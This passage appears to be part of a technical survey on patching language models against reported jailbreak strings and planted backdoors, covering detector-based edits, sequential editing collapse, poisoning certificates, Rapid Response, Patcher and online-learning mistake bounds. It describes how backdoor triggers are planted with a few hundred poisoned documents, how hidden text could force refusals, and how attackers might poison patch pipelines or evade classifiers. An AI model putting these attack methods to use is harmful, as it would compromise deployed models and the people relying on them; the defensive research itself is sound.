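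An adversarial string is found by searching, so treating it as random is hard to justify. The selectivity theorem suits a bug report better because it allows any fixed prompt, but it requires the other prompts to be random. Even with a false-activation rate of 0.01% among ordinary prompts, an attacker could look for harmless text that activates the detector and hide it in a web page, so that an assistant refuses to summarise the page.

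The larger problem is the prompts the detector misses. The theorem holds for any distribution, so D can also be the prompts an attacker would send, such as a random request followed by the reported suffix. If the features of these prompts are as spread out as those of ordinary text in GPT-J, the theorem implies that the detector fires on at most 0.22% of them. The patch would then provably fail almost always under the any-context target.

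How spread out the features are depends on the model and the string, but they can move a lot when the surrounding text changes. The detector uses the features at the prompt's last token, which also reflect everything before it. This may be why GRACE's success rate more than halved when Yang and colleagues put task instructions before the question.

The backdoor experiments support the same conclusion. Sutton and colleagues planted backdoors with triggers that contained random typos, and other misspellings of the same prompt rarely activated them. Other triggers consisted of an unrelated Wikipedia sentence followed by an ordinary prompt. They discarded any trigger for which the ordinary prompt alone would activate the backdoor, so the results don't measure how often a typical edit leaves such variants unaffected, but they do show that suitable triggers are easy to find.

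A stealth edit is therefore a good way to meet the exact-input target. It does much the same job as a blocklist entry, but it also works in a model that people download.

### Narrow and wide detectors

A wider detector catches more variants but also more harmless prompts. Raising θ from 0.005 to 0.05 widens the angle from 5.7° to 18°. The selectivity theorem's upper bound on how often the detector fires is then 10% or higher in most layers of most of the models. GRACE has the same trade-off. It answered more rephrased questions correctly with a large initial radius, but best preserved the model's original performance with a small one.

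The developer can run the suffix after many requests and point the detector at the average of the resulting feature vectors, instead of widening a detector around one prompt. This works only if the vectors are similar. Suppose there are 25 of them, each of length 1. If they are all perpendicular to each other, each has an inner product of only 0.2 with the direction of their average. The threshold must be 0.2 or lower to catch them all, and at 0.2 the bound on false activations in 50 dimensions is 37%. If every pair has an inner product of 0.5, the threshold can be 0.72, and the bound falls to about two in a million. Gorban and Tyukin describe a similar theorem, in which a group of errors is much easier to separate when the errors are positively correlated.

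A developer can measure these inner products before choosing a patch. If they are low, a single detector in that layer will either miss many uses of the suffix or block many harmless prompts. The developer could try another layer or use several detectors.

Harmless prompts may also cluster, with many packed into a small region. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) argue in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* that such clusters matter more as the number of corrections grows, and that the simpler separation theorems no longer apply. For a jailbreak patch, the difficult cluster might be questions from people who study jailbreaks. If the reported prompt lies among them, a detector could have a tiny average error rate and still block most of those questions.

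### How many edits can a model take?

A developer who receives thousands of reports may need thousands of patches. Many correctors can be used together fairly well because a detector that doesn't fire leaves the model's output unchanged, but their false alarms add up. If each of 10,000 detectors fires on one harmless prompt in a million, together they could block up to 1% of harmless prompts.

Repeated edits to shared weights work much less well. In 2024, Gu et al. and Gupta et al. reported that long runs of edits damaged models' general abilities and made them forget earlier edits. Liu et al. report that methods that ignore earlier edits typically degrade after only a few hundred edits.

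Newer methods allow more edits before performance collapses, but the limit varies by model. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) reports 15,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, but stops at 5,000 for Qwen2.5 7B because further edits caused severe collapse. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), scores on general language tasks fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits under older methods, while a new method avoided collapse through all 20,877. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) also reports that editing performance under earlier methods had deteriorated significantly by 4,000 edits.

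Repeated edits may make a model collapse by damaging the directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effect. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that general abilities are concentrated in these directions, and that the directions stayed nearly intact in early rounds of editing and then degraded as the model collapsed. This is a correlation, but it fits the way collapse often comes suddenly after a long stable period.

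Liu and colleagues explain collapse by the growth of the weights. They prove upper limits on the norm of an edited matrix after t edits, assuming that the keys and the required corrections stay bounded:

- If each edit ignores earlier ones, the limit grows in proportion to t.
- If each edit also protects the keys of earlier ones, as AlphaEdit does, it grows with the logarithm of t.
- If each step gives the same matrix as making all the edits at once, it doesn't grow with t.

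The paper derives an update rule that achieves this last property for single-layer edits. The rule keeps a running summary of the earlier keys, so the developer doesn't have to store every edit. MEMIT (which extends ROME to many facts) and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B. With the new rule, Qwen3-8B still gave the edited answer 91.3% of the time after 10,000 edits. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000.

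Locality was poor despite these stable scores. On unrelated questions from one dataset, the edited model kept its original output only 11.3% of the time after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. On another dataset, the figures were 38.2% and 37.2%. Most of this damage had already occurred after 1,000 edits, when the general test scores were good.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found the opposite in three of the five combinations of model and method tested. After 1,000 edits, the model's MMLU score in these three fell to the level of random guessing, although every edit still worked and locality looked normal. One was AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, where the score fell from 62.75% to 27.5%. In other studies, models collapsed only after many more edits, so batch sizes and settings probably matter a lot. Anand used the published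 settings, except that the sample of ordinary text the method relies on was reduced from 100,000 to 20,000.

Even a model that passes all of these tests may have changed. A carefully tuned adapter left the MMLU score unchanged at 62.75% after 1,000 edits but made the model worse at deciding which documents to trust, even on facts that Anand had never edited. In a stress test where each question came with correct, outdated and deliberately misleading documents, one of each, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. In a related test of how well its confidence tracked its mistakes, random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect. The damage therefore came from the direction of the edits, and measuring their norm or running a standard benchmark would not have revealed it.

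## How many additional training examples are needed?

A corrector needs only one example, the reported prompt. Developers more often fine-tune the model on a set D of extra examples and hope that this stops the string. One example may be enough for this too, or a million may be too few, depending on how strongly training on each example changes the model's score for the string.

### What one training step does

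Fine-tuning takes an example z, computes a loss that is high when the model answers z wrongly, and moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. As before, a positive score means that the model answers and a negative score means that it refuses, and g(x) is the gradient of the score of x. If z is a prompt the model should refuse, one step changes the score of the string s by about

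−η · c · g(z)·g(s).

Here η is the step size and c is the slope of the loss, the rate at which the loss falls as the score of z falls. In the toy linear model, the gradient of a prompt's score is simply its feature vector. The string has features (3, 4) and its score has to fall by 3. With η = 0.01 and c = 1, the number of steps depends on the inner product:

| Training example | Features | Inner product with s | Change in the score of s per step | Steps needed |
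|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string itself | (3, 4) | 25 | −0.25 | 12 |
| A related prompt | (1, 0.5) | 5 | −0.05 | 60 |
| An unrelated prompt | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | never works |
| An opposed prompt | (1, −2) | −5 | +0.05 | makes it worse |

The table gives the number of training steps, and a developer can take all 12 steps on a single example. Sixty steps could be 60 passes over one related prompt or one pass over 60 related prompts. The number of examples is therefore not very informative without the training procedure.

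Twelve steps on the string add up to (−0.36, −0.48), exactly the minimum-norm patch found earlier. They also lower the score of the harmless prompt (1, 0) by 0.36. Sixty steps on the related prompt lower that score by 0.6, so training on a less relevant example takes longer and does more damage. To limit the damage, developers usually add harmless prompts with their original answers, which also count towards D.

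In practice, the slope c varies instead of staying at 1. With the logistic loss, a standard choice, it is about 0.88 at a score of 2 and 0.27 at a score of −1, so training on the string takes 22 steps instead of 12. If the model already refuses z firmly, c is close to zero and training on z does almost nothing. In a jailbreak, a deployed model usually refuses the plain request and fails only when the suffix is there, so training on thousands of plain requests paired with refusals might do very little to make it resist the suffix.

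This formula, too, holds only for small steps in a neural network. A developer can still compute g(z)·g(s) for a few hundred candidate examples before training and drop the ones that would have no effect.

### Poisoning certificates as lower bounds

An attacker who poisons training data adds examples to change a model's answer to a chosen input. A developer who patches a model by adding examples does the same thing for a good reason, so any theorem about how many examples this takes applies to both.

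Some of these theorems are certificates against poisoning, which guarantee that a classifier will keep its answer to a particular input unless someone adds or removes more than ρ training examples. A developer who wants to change that answer therefore needs to add or remove at least ρ + 1 examples.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by splitting the training examples into k groups. A fixed hash of each example's content determines which group it joins. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every input. An added example joins only one group, so it can change only one model's vote.

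Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 to answer the reported prompt. Each changed vote reduces the lead by two, so 14 added examples can at best bring the vote to 26 to 24, and 15 can bring it to 25 to 25. The developer therefore needs at least 15 examples to remove the majority. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label with the lower number, so the minimum is 16 if that label is the one for answering the prompt.

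Fifteen examples are enough only if each one lands in a different group whose model voted for the old answer and flips that model's vote. The developer knows the hash function and can reword examples until they land in the right groups, but can't guarantee that they will flip the votes. A practical advantage of the method is that the developer retrains only the models whose groups changed.

A classifier that resists poisoning is also harder to patch with data. Levine and Feizi proved that, for at least half of the test images in a set of handwritten digits, changing their classifier's answer would take more than 500 added or removed training images. For CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, it would take at least ten.

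These certificates also cover inputs that contain a backdoor trigger, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). Each certificate applies to only one complete input. Under the any-context target, the developer must change the answer in every context, so the largest certificate sets the minimum number of examples. If the models vote 48 to 2 after some other request, the developer needs at least 23 examples.

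Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to answer an input correctly, then changing about N/n examples in a training set of N is enough to make any method answer that input incorrectly. With N = 1,000,000 and n = 10,000, this would be about 100 changes, up to a constant factor.

The conjecture has been proved for a few simple tasks, including one in which the inputs have nothing in common and a model can only memorise them. A gibberish suffix is somewhat similar, because ordinary training data contain almost no information about it, so a small number of examples should be enough to override the model's current response. But the conjecture allows training examples to be removed as well as added, and it implies only that the old answer becomes no more likely than a random guess,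 whereas a developer also needs the new answer to be a refusal.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning has no such bound

Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for ordinary fine-tuning of a large language model. The voting method works because each example affects only one of its 50 models. In fine-tuning, an example can change every weight, which then affects every later step. The developer can also repeat an example any number of times. Without limits on repetition and step size, the only safe lower bound is one example.

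A bound becomes possible if the developer limits the training procedure. Suppose no gradient may be longer than G, and training takes K steps of size η. The weights then move a distance of at most KηG. A successful patch has to move them by at least (m + γ)/L, where L limits how fast the string's score responds to the weights. So

K ≥ (m + γ) / (ηGL).

In the toy model, G and L are both 5, so the formula gives 3/(0.01 × 5 × 5) = 12 steps, which is exactly right.

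The inequality still holds for a large model, but using it requires a value for L, and the provable values are very loose. If the gap were 21,000-fold, as Weng and colleagues found in one layer of a small digit classifier, the proven minimum would be one step even when training actually needed 1,000. The inequality gives a minimum number of steps, which is also a minimum number of examples only if training uses each example once.

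### Evidence from planted triggers

Poisoning experiments show how many examples it takes to tie a behaviour to a string. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger, to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

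Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to patching a deployed model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A patch trains the opposite behaviour, refusing when the string appears, and a few hundred examples is a reasonable first guess for that too.

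The position of the examples also mattered. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, where the attack worked well with 100 or more. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. The larger number is the relevant one for a patch, which always comes at the end.

In a related experiment, putting more poisoned examples in each batch (the examples used for one training step) raised the total number needed. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. This fits the gradient account, in which the number of steps matters and the number of examples is only a rough proxy for it.

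The planted behaviour was also precise, and triggers that only resembled the real one mostly did not set it off in the fine-tuned models. This precision would help a patch's locality but make the neighbourhood target harder to meet, because a refusal learned this way might not cover a suffix with two changed tokens unless D includes such suffixes.

Removing a planted behaviour also seems to take a moderate amount of data. *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a press report on the same research, describes a backdoor installed with 250 bad examples. Training the model on 50 to 100 examples of ignoring the trigger made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost eliminated it. The backdoors were simple, and the models were much smaller than current commercial ones.

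### Certified updates from machine unlearning

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training examples from a trained model, for instance when someone withdraws permission to use their photos. It provides a guarantee about an update without full retraining, which seems close to what UK AISI asks for.

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines certified removal as an update after which nobody should be able to distinguish the model from one that never saw the data. Training involves some randomness, so the definition compares probabilities. For any set of possible models, the probability that the update produces a model in the set must be within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining without the data does.

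Their method applies to linear classifiers trained with a smooth convex loss and a penalty on the size of the weights. This training objective has a single minimum, where retraining would end. The method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate that minimum in one step, and random noise in the original training hides the remaining error. The same step can estimate the effect of adding examples. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex, so the method's guarantee doesn't carry over to a language model. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) relaxes another requirement, that the developer still has the original training data.

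Even where the certificate holds, it guarantees only that the updated model resembles a retrained one. With ε = 0.1, their probabilities of failing on the string can differ by a factor of at most about 1.105. If a retrained model would fail 5% of the time, the updated model fails at most 5.5% of the time. If a retrained model would fail 90% of the time, the updated model fails at least 81% of the time.

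Removing training documents is useful if someone used them to plant a backdoor and the developer can identify them, because a model trained without them would probably not respond to the trigger. A suffix found by automatic search usually wasn't planted through documents, so the developer has none to remove.

### Rapid Response

The most common way to patch a system with more training data is to retrain the safety classifier in front of the model, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works when the developer has seen only one successful attack of each kind.

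They used six attack techniques. One writes the request in a cipher, another fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying, and a third leads up to the forbidden topic over several messages. For each technique, the patch took three steps:

1. Take one successful attack.
2. Have a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, summarise the technique and write 1,000 similar attacks that ask for other harmful things.
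3. Fine-tune the classifier Llama Guard 2 on these attacks and on ordinary user queries, then set its threshold so that it refuses about as many prompts as before.

The patched classifier protected three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and cut the average success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold. Peng and colleagues also tested unfamiliar variants of each technique. For example, they trained the classifier on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes and tested it on requests in Morse code. The success rate of such variants fell more than 15-fold. The classifier refused only slightly more ordinary queries than before.

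Adding generated attacks reduced the average attack success rate across both kinds of test from about 12% with none to about 1.3% with 1,000 per technique. For the comparison with none, Peng and colleagues repeated the one observed attack until the dataset was equally large, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. Training on copies of one attack reinforces every change it makes to the weights, including those specific to its topic or wording. Training on variants probably reinforces mainly the changes related to their shared technique.

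More variants helped weaker defences less. Attack success rates against defences that matched text patterns or classified a numerical summary of the prompt roughly halved as the number of variants grew. About 40% fewer attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned classifier with the most capable generator than with the least capable, though the trend across generators wasn't steady.

These are strong results for six reported attacks, but all the models and attacks date from 2024 or earlier. The test attacks came from fixed recipes, and nobody searched for new strings against the patched classifier, so the results meet only the weaker reading of the attack-class target. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may be able to design attacks that evade it. They also warn that the method may be inadequate where a single harmful reply could do serious damage, because the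 developer can respond only after an attack has succeeded.

*Rapid Poison* reports that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its deployed safeguards, and shows that attackers can poison the pipeline that generates the patch data.

### Classifiers that keep learning

Later research treats patching as a continuing process rather than a single fix. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) shows why a fixed classifier isn't enough. Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts but a substantially smaller share of 300 versions of them rewritten with jailbreak techniques absent from its training data.

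*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that runs behind a classifier in production and monitors live traffic for failures caused by new jailbreak techniques or new categories of harm. When it confirms one, three AI agents produce an updated version of the classifier. The tests covered three techniques and three categories that had come up during operation, which makes them more realistic than tests that use attacks from a standard benchmark.

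*DARWIN* (2026) continually trains its classifier on jailbreaks that an attacking system generates, so it needs no reports. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any classifier it was compared with. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches the web for new jailbreaks and write-ups about them, and adds what it finds to a knowledge base that its detectors use. It detected 93.9% of attacks in tests with more than 1,400 harmful queries and ten techniques.

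A developer with one urgent report would still have to test that string separately, because a classifier that catches 95% of the attacks in a benchmark may miss the reported one every time.

### Patcher

Patching the model itself from a single report is harder, because the developer may not know which part of the prompt caused the failure. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for backdoored models. It assumes the developer has the model's weights, one prompt with the unsafe reply it produced, and a small set of clean prompts. The developer hasn't seen the poisoned training data and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

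Patcher first locates the trigger. It computes how sensitive the probability of the reported reply is to each token in the prompt, then sorts the tokens into high- and low-sensitivity groups. It treats the high-sensitivity group as the trigger, so the developer doesn't have to guess the trigger's length. In most tests this method found more than 90% of the trigger's tokens, and between 81% and 91% of the tokens it selected belonged to the trigger.

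It then fine-tunes an adapter on three sets of examples:

- 150 harmful requests with the suspected trigger inserted at random positions, each paired with a fixed refusal;
- the same 150 requests without the trigger, also paired with the refusal;
- 150 harmless prompts with ordinary answers.

The training objective rewards refusals on the harmful requests. It also penalises changes in the model's token probabilities on the requests without the trigger and on the harmless prompts.

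The main tests used five kinds of backdoor, mostly with the trigger "Current year: 2026". On Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to classify sentiment, 95% to 99% of harmful requests with the trigger succeeded before the patch, and at most 1% did afterwards. The model's accuracy at classifying sentiment fell from about 95% to between 92% and 94%. On three other tasks, at most 5% of the attacks still worked after the patch.

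Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred prompts. These are the results for the sentiment model with different numbers of clean prompts, harmful and harmless together:

| Clean prompts | Attacks that still succeeded | Accuracy on the model's task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7–10% | 93–94% |
| 300 | 0–1% | 92–94% |
| 1,250 | 0–1% | 92–93% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 91–93% |

When Gao and colleagues trained only on harmful requests without the trigger, attacks still succeeded 88% to 96% of the time. The gradient account predicts this, because the backdoored model already refused those requests and had little to learn from them.

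Removing the penalties on changed probabilities stopped the attacks, but the model's accuracy fell to 49%, about chance on a task with two answers. Replacing those penalties with an L2-style penalty had the same effect. This supports the earlier advice to limit changes in a model's outputs rather than rely on a norm.

Finding the trigger isn't enough on its own. When Gao and colleagues gave the exact trigger to Mudjacking, an older patching method, attacks still succeeded 10% to 32% of the time.

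Gao and colleagues also tried to defeat Patcher with backdoors designed against it. Some triggers moved around the prompt or contained random line breaks, and one was a described situation instead of a fixed phrase. At most 2% of these attacks survived the patch. A backdoor with two triggers needed two rounds of patching, and they assumed that the reported prompt contained both. If a report contains only one trigger, the developer has no obvious way to learn about the other.

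### What Patcher proves

Gao and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which hold on average over the patch data. If the average loss on the harmful prompts is at most ε, then the average probability of the fixed refusal is at least e^(−ε), which is 99% for ε = 0.01. But the model can still fail on an individual prompt. With the same average loss, if all the loss on the 300 harmful prompts comes from one of them, that prompt has a loss of 3, and the model refuses it with a probability of only 5%.

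The other guarantee limits how much the patch changes the model's token probabilities on prompts where its behavior should stay the same. If the total penalty per reply averages 0.1 and every reply has at least 20 tokens, the next-token distribution changes by at most 5 percentage points on average. This bound applies to the stored replies to the prompts in the patch data.

So the theorems don't prove that the string is ruled out in every context. The evidence for that is the test on new harmful requests, which is good evidence but covers only the models and planted triggers in the experiments. Patcher's method for locating a trigger might also work on a suffix found by automatic search, but the attacker could then search for another suffix.

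### Can one example be enough?

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a single refusal example can restore the safety of a model damaged by fine-tuning. The example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a short refusal. Training takes ten passes and a minute or two of computing time.

The most relevant test used a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful requests with the trigger succeeded 92.7% of the time before the patch and never afterwards, although the training example didn't contain the trigger. The patch was less effective on other models, where it restored roughly the original level of safety. The success rate with the trigger fell from 82.4% to 18.2% on Mistral 7B and from 92.7% to 10.6% on Qwen2.5 7B.

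Zhang and colleagues explain this using the gradients of refusal examples. Twenty directions in each weight matrix contain 86% to 95% of a refusal gradient's squared size, depending on the model, and different refusals mostly share those directions. One general refusal therefore has nearly the same effect as a large set. Refusals of more specific requests worked less well. On a damaged Llama 2 model, a refusal about malware left 16.4% of attacks working, while two of the three general refusals tested each left none. Adding more examples improved safety only a little and made the models worse at their tasks.

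The count of one example is a little misleading, because an algorithm chose that example from 256 candidates. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the number of training steps doesn't depend on the size of the model, under assumptions about the shape of the loss. Standard results for gradient descent already show this under similar conditions. The theorem also covers only the loss on the training data, so it doesn't show that the model will refuse anything outside that data.

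Gao and colleagues got very different results when they tested the same method on their own backdoors. On the Llama sentiment model, attacks with the trigger still succeeded 83% to 97% of the time. The most likely reason is the amount of poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues used 100 examples with the trigger, whereas Gao and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned examples and also taught the model to refuse the same requests when the trigger was absent. Training that model on more refusals without the trigger therefore teaches it almost nothing new.

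A suffix found by search looks more like the harder case, because the deployed model already refuses the same request without the suffix. Training on one general refusal may repair a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but there is little reason to expect it to stop a suffix that works on a model that still does.

### Prefixes and retrieved examples

A developer can also train a patch that leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch made of 50 learned vectors placed in front of every prompt. The model processes these "virtual tokens" like ordinary ones, but training can set them to any values. For Llama 2 7B, the patch has about 205,000 numbers, 0.003% as many as the model has, so a company could send it to customers as a small file.

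The training data come from a safer reference model. Arif and colleagues first train the prefix to make the original model imitate the reference model's replies. They then train it on pairs of replies to favor the reference model's reply over the original model's. They keep only pairs in which the preferred reply is clearly safer and acceptable in itself. In tests on toxic language and gender bias, the patched models came close to the reference models, and their text remained about as fluent.

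To stop a particular string with this method, the developer needs a reference model that already handles the string safely. If no such model exists, the developer has to write the safe replies or generate them some other way. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also leave the prefix out.

The prefix did poorly against planted triggers. When Gao and colleagues tested it on the sentiment model, four of the five backdoors still worked at least 90% of the time, and the fifth worked 20% of the time. This isn't very surprising, because Arif and colleagues designed the method for broad problems such as toxic language.

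*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, by Chen, Wei and colleagues, describes a defense that requires no additional training. They found that adding even a minimal set of safe examples against one jailbreak to the model's input makes the model much more robust to that kind of attack. Their system stores such examples and retrieves relevant ones when a new prompt arrives, so a developer can respond to a report by adding an entry. The retrieved examples lengthen the input for each request, and the patch works only if the system retrieves the right example and the model follows it.

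### Reported attacks and generated examples

Claims that a patch needs "one example" usually count only reported failures, while most of the training data come from elsewhere.

| Source | Reported failures | Other data | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 1 per technique | up to 1,000 generated attacks per technique, plus ordinary queries | the safety classifier |
| Gao and colleagues | 1 | 150 harmful prompts, with and without the trigger, and 150 harmless ones | an adapter |
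| Zhang and colleagues | none | 1 refusal, chosen from 256 | the model's weights |
| Arif and colleagues | none | replies from a safer model | 50 virtual tokens |

The difference matters for what anyone can prove. A standard theorem in learning theory gives a number of examples that is certainly enough, if failures on random prompts are all the developer cares about. Suppose the developer picks a patch from M possible ones, and it works on all n training prompts, drawn independently from some distribution. A patch that fails on more than a share p of that distribution would pass all n prompts with a probability of at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up this probability over all M patches shows that, with 95% confidence, the chosen patch fails on at most a share p if

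n ≥ (ln M + 3) / p.

For the 50 virtual tokens, stored with 16 bits per number, ln M is about 2.3 million, so a guarantee of at most 1% failures would need about 230 million prompts. If the developer instead fixes a detector's direction in advance and uses the data only to choose a 16-bit threshold, ln M is about 11 and 1,400 prompts are enough. The guarantee needs few prompts only when the data determine very little about the patch. Experiments such as Patcher's get good results with far fewer examples than the theorem requires, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much data a patch needs in practice.

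The guarantee also covers only the distribution the prompts came from. If Llama 3.1 70B writes the training attacks, the theorem applies to other attacks that Llama 3.1 70B would write in response to the same instructions. Real attackers may write quite different ones, and in Rapid Response a modest change of style cut the improvement from 240-fold to 15-fold. Even the simple threshold would need about 1,400 independent reports involving the same string to get the 1% guarantee for real attacks, and a developer can't wait for that many before releasing a patch.

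## If each new string is patched, does the process end?

A developer who can't wait for 1,400 reports will release a patch after each one. Learning theorists call this online learning. Prompts arrive one at a time, the system answers or refuses each, and someone points out any mistake. The developer then updates the system before the next prompt. An attacker may choose the prompts, so the theory assumes nothing about their distribution. It bounds the total number of mistakes, including refusals of harmless requests, instead of the failure rate.

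### A million rules and 20 mistakes

Suppose the developer has 1,048,576 candidate rules for deciding which prompts to refuse, and one of them is right about every prompt. The developer could use one rule until it makes a mistake, then discard it and try another. In the worst case, the developer reaches the right rule only after 1,048,575 mistakes.

The halving algorithm does much better. All the remaining rules vote on each prompt, and the system follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, the developer crosses out every rule that voted with it, which is at least half of them. After 20 mistakes only one rule is left. The developer never crosses out the right rule, so this must be it, and there is no 21st mistake. In general, N rules allow at most log₂ N mistakes, whatever the attacker does.

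This bound equals the number of bits needed to specify a patch. A threshold stored with 16 bits allows at most 16 mistakes. The prefix of 50 virtual tokens described earlier allows 3.3 million, and the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, allow 128 billion. A limit of 128 billion mistakes is too high to be useful in practice, and nobody could hold a vote among every possible set of weights.

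### The Littlestone dimension

The halving bound can be much higher than the number of mistakes the developer has to make. Suppose each of the million rules refuses exactly one string, and no two refuse the same one. The developer can answer every string until the first mistake, which shows which string to refuse, so the developer makes at most one mistake.

The exact worst-case number of mistakes is the Littlestone dimension, which is defined using a tree of the attacker's possible prompts. Each prompt has two branches, one for each response that could be correct. The attacker starts with the prompt at the top, declares the system's response wrong whatever it was, and follows the branch for the other response to the next prompt. The attacker can continue only while some candidate rule agrees with all the declared answers. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree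 in which every path has a candidate rule that agrees with all the answers along it.

If the dimension is d, an attacker can force d mistakes on any system that doesn't respond at random, and the developer can guarantee no more than d. For each prompt, the developer splits the remaining rules into those that would refuse and those that would answer, then follows the group with the larger dimension. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because joining their trees under this prompt would give a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore leaves a group with a smaller dimension than before.

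Suppose a classifier gives each prompt a risk score and the developer only has to find the right cutoff. With 1,048,576 possible cutoffs, the attacker can halve the remaining range 20 times by picking a prompt in the middle of it each time, so the dimension is 20. If the cutoff can be any real number, the attacker can keep halving the range forever, and the dimension is infinite. Yet about 300 randomly drawn, labelled prompts are enough to find a cutoff with an error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. So even when a rule is easy to learn from random prompts, there may be no limit on the number of mistakes an attacker can force.

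### Strings with nothing in common

The process can also be long because the strings are unrelated. Suppose k strings make the model misbehave, and knowing some of them gives no clue to the others. The set of possible rules then includes every way of refusing up to k strings, and its Littlestone dimension is k. The developer may need k patches. A plain blocklist needs no more than that, and no method of updating can guarantee fewer.

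Real jailbreaks usually have more in common than this. In the Rapid Response experiments, a defense built from one attack and generated variants of it stopped most new attacks made with the same technique. If every working string came from one of 20 techniques, and each patch stopped a whole technique, 20 patches would be enough, but it is hard to know that the list of techniques is complete.

Geometry can also limit the number of mistakes. Suppose all feature vectors have length 1, and some unit vector u has an inner product of at least γ with every harmful prompt's features and at most −γ with every harmless prompt's features. The perceptron algorithm searches for such a direction. It starts with w = 0 and refuses a prompt x when w·φ(x) is positive. It adds a prompt's features to w after letting a harmful prompt through, and subtracts the prompt's features from w after refusing a harmless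 one.

Each mistake raises w·u by at least γ. It raises ‖w‖² by at most 1, because w·φ(x) was zero or had the wrong sign. After M mistakes, then,

Mγ ≤ w·u ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √M,

so M is at most 1/γ². A margin of 0.1 allows 100 mistakes and a margin of 0.01 allows 10,000, however many features there are. The bound applies to a detector that reads fixed features, like the correctors described earlier. It fails if an attacker can find harmful prompts whose features lie arbitrarily close to those of harmless ones.

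### When the developer doesn't know what the attacker can change

Most robustness theory starts with a list of permitted changes, such as "up to 20 added tokens", but a developer with a bug report usually has no such list. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) asked what a developer can still guarantee by learning from the attacks.

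In their model, each ordinary input x has a set U(x) of altered versions, which the developer doesn't know. All of them have the same correct label as x. For example, a request for malware is still a request for malware after someone adds a suffix. The developer has labelled examples of ordinary inputs and learns about U in one of three ways:

| Source of attacks | What it gives the developer | What the developer can guarantee |
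|---|---|---|
| A perfect attack oracle | for any classifier and input, an altered version that fools the classifier, or confirmation that none exists | few ordinary inputs have any altered version that fools the final classifier |
| A fixed attack program, which may miss some attacks | whatever the program finds | the same program rarely succeeds against the final classifier |
| A live attacker who knows the current classifier | each successful attack, with its correct label | a limit on the total number of successful attacks |

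The developer can run a simple procedure called CycleRobust, which goes through the training inputs and uses the oracle to attack each one. Whenever an attack succeeds, the procedure updates the classifier with the altered input. It stops after a complete pass in which no attack succeeds. If the Littlestone dimension is 20 and the target failure rate is 1%, CycleRobust needs roughly 2,000 inputs and 40,000 calls to the oracle, ignoring constant factors. Montasser and colleagues also give a procedure that can need far fewer inputs, but its number of oracle calls can grow exponentially.

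A perfect oracle is generally impractical, because for a chatbot it would have to find a working suffix among all the possible ones or prove that none exists. The fixed program is more realistic, because automatic suffix searches already exist. The developer updates the classifier each time an attack succeeds and releases the first version that survives enough attacks in a row. With a dimension of 20, surviving about 600 attacks in a row on random inputs shows with 95% confidence that the program succeeds less than 1% of the time, though a better attack program might still succeed every time.

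The live-attacker setting is closest to what happens after deployment. If some rule in the set classifies every altered input correctly, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension of the set. This is because the attacks are then a sequence of inputs labelled by that rule, so the ordinary mistake bound applies. The bound holds even if the attacker adapts to every patch, and the developer never has to specify an attack class.

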